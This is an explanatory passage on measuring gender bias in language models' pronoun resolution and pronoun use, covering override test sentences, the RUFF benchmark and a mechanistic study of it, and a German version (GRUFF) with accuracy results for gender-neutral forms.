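Researchers can test directly for the harmful use of gender by writing sentences in which the gender expectation is wrong but the text makes the right answer clear. In Cao and Daumé's example "Tom regards herself in the mirror", two systems linked "herself" to Mary instead of Tom. In another of their examples, "As the son of a military father, she faced many challenges to be accepted", neither system linked "she" to the son.

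An error on these sentences is stronger evidence of bias than a fall on MAP. Each sentence rules out the answer that gender suggests, so the system can't have relied on gender for lack of other evidence. The words are all familiar, so the system should be able to process them. The system misidentifies the person who departs from the expectation, so it's clear who would be harmed. The test also doesn't penalize a system for using gender sensibly in ordinary sentences.

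The test still needs controls. A system that also fails on "Tom regards himself in the mirror" has trouble with reflexive pronouns in general. Some readers may take "herself" in "Tom regards herself in the mirror" for a typo, so researchers should also test people on the same sentences. Longer passages that state Tom's pronouns beforehand would make that misreading less likely.

The RUFF test applies the same idea to choosing pronouns. A passage introduces someone by occupation and gives their pronoun, and the model has to use that pronoun again later. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found models were most accurate with "he", then "she", then "they", and least accurate with "xe". Adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors.

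One of their examples refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model must give the technician's pronoun. A model that answers "they" may have kept track of the technician. Answering "he" suggests that it followed the stereotype about technicians, and answering "she" suggests that it repeated the last pronoun. An accuracy score counts "he" and "she" as the same error, although only "he" fits the stereotype.

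Accuracy also doesn't show why an answer is right. If the passage introduces the technician as "he", a model can answer correctly from the stereotype alone. Trinley and colleagues examined the internal workings of ten language models and found signs that they use the stereotype, the last pronoun and a process that tracks the person. They combined the three in a simple formula that predicts how likely a model is to choose each pronoun. The predictions were close to the models' choices, with a similarity between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 means identical. In eight of the ten models, leaving out both the stereotype and the last pronoun worsened the predictions more than leaving out any other pair. Leaving out only the process that tracks the person made little difference and sometimes improved the predictions.

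In RUFF, models supply a pronoun rather than choose an antecedent, so these results don't directly explain MAP scores. But they suggest that override tests would be better if the stereotype, the most recent mention and the correct reading each led to a different answer. Researchers could then tell from a model's errors whether it had followed the stereotype or the most recent mention.

### Languages with grammatical gender

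Cao and Daumé say the main limitation of their work is that it covers only English. English nouns for jobs mostly don't specify gender, which is why "The nurse and the actor visited her mother" is hard to resolve. In their similar Arabic example, a singer and an actor see "her mother", but the forms of the nouns show that the singer is male and the actor female, so the reader doesn't need a stereotype to resolve "her". Replacing the names, titles and pronouns would not remove the gender shown by those nouns.

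German articles, nouns and adjectives can all show gender, so an editor would have to change more than the pronoun. "The vet" is "der Tierarzt" for a man and "die Tierärztin" for a woman, and "a young doctor" is "ein junger Arzt" or "eine junge Ärztin". The noun edit would have to cover most words for jobs and roles, not just family terms and a few pairs like "actor" and "actress". German also has no ready equivalent of singular "they", because the German word for "they", "sie", also means "she".

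Gender-neutral forms do exist. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, built a German version of RUFF that uses two sets of them. They ran seven language models on passages that state each person's pronoun, with up to five sentences about someone else in between:

| Form | "The vet" | Pronoun | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der Tierarzt | er | 66.5% |
| Feminine | die Tierärztin | sie | 63.2% |
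| Neutral, "de-e" system | de Tierarzte | en | 23.5% |
| Neutral, with an asterisk | dier Tierarzt*in | xier | 66.7% |

The separate scores for each pronoun show which people the models serve worse. The models did far worse with "en" than with the other three pronouns, which didn't differ significantly from one another. An average over all four would have hidden this gap. The three human annotators filled in the pronoun correctly in all 600 passages they checked.

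An editor hiding gender in a German version of MAP would have to choose one of these systems, and Mewes and colleagues note that German speakers haven't agreed on one. The edit would change the article, the noun and the pronoun together, all to forms that are rare in a model's training data, so a fall in accuracy would be even harder to attribute to gender than in English.

A fall in accuracy would also be weaker evidence of bias in German. German grammar is enough to match "sie" to "die Tierärztin" (the female vet), without guessing the vet's gender. When the passage didn't state a pronoun, the models followed the noun's gender almost perfectly for masculine and feminine forms, as a competent speaker would. A system might therefore lose accuracy after an editor removed the gendered endings only because it had been reading German correctly.

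The endings do allow an override test, because they mark the person's gender. Mewes and colleagues found that models sometimes chose a pronoun that contradicted both the article and the noun. The errors were more often masculine for hairdressers and chefs, and more often feminine for cashiers and stockbrokers. The results for hairdressers and stockbrokers are odd if the cause is a social stereotype. The pattern also changed between grammatical cases within the same model, so some of it may be noise.
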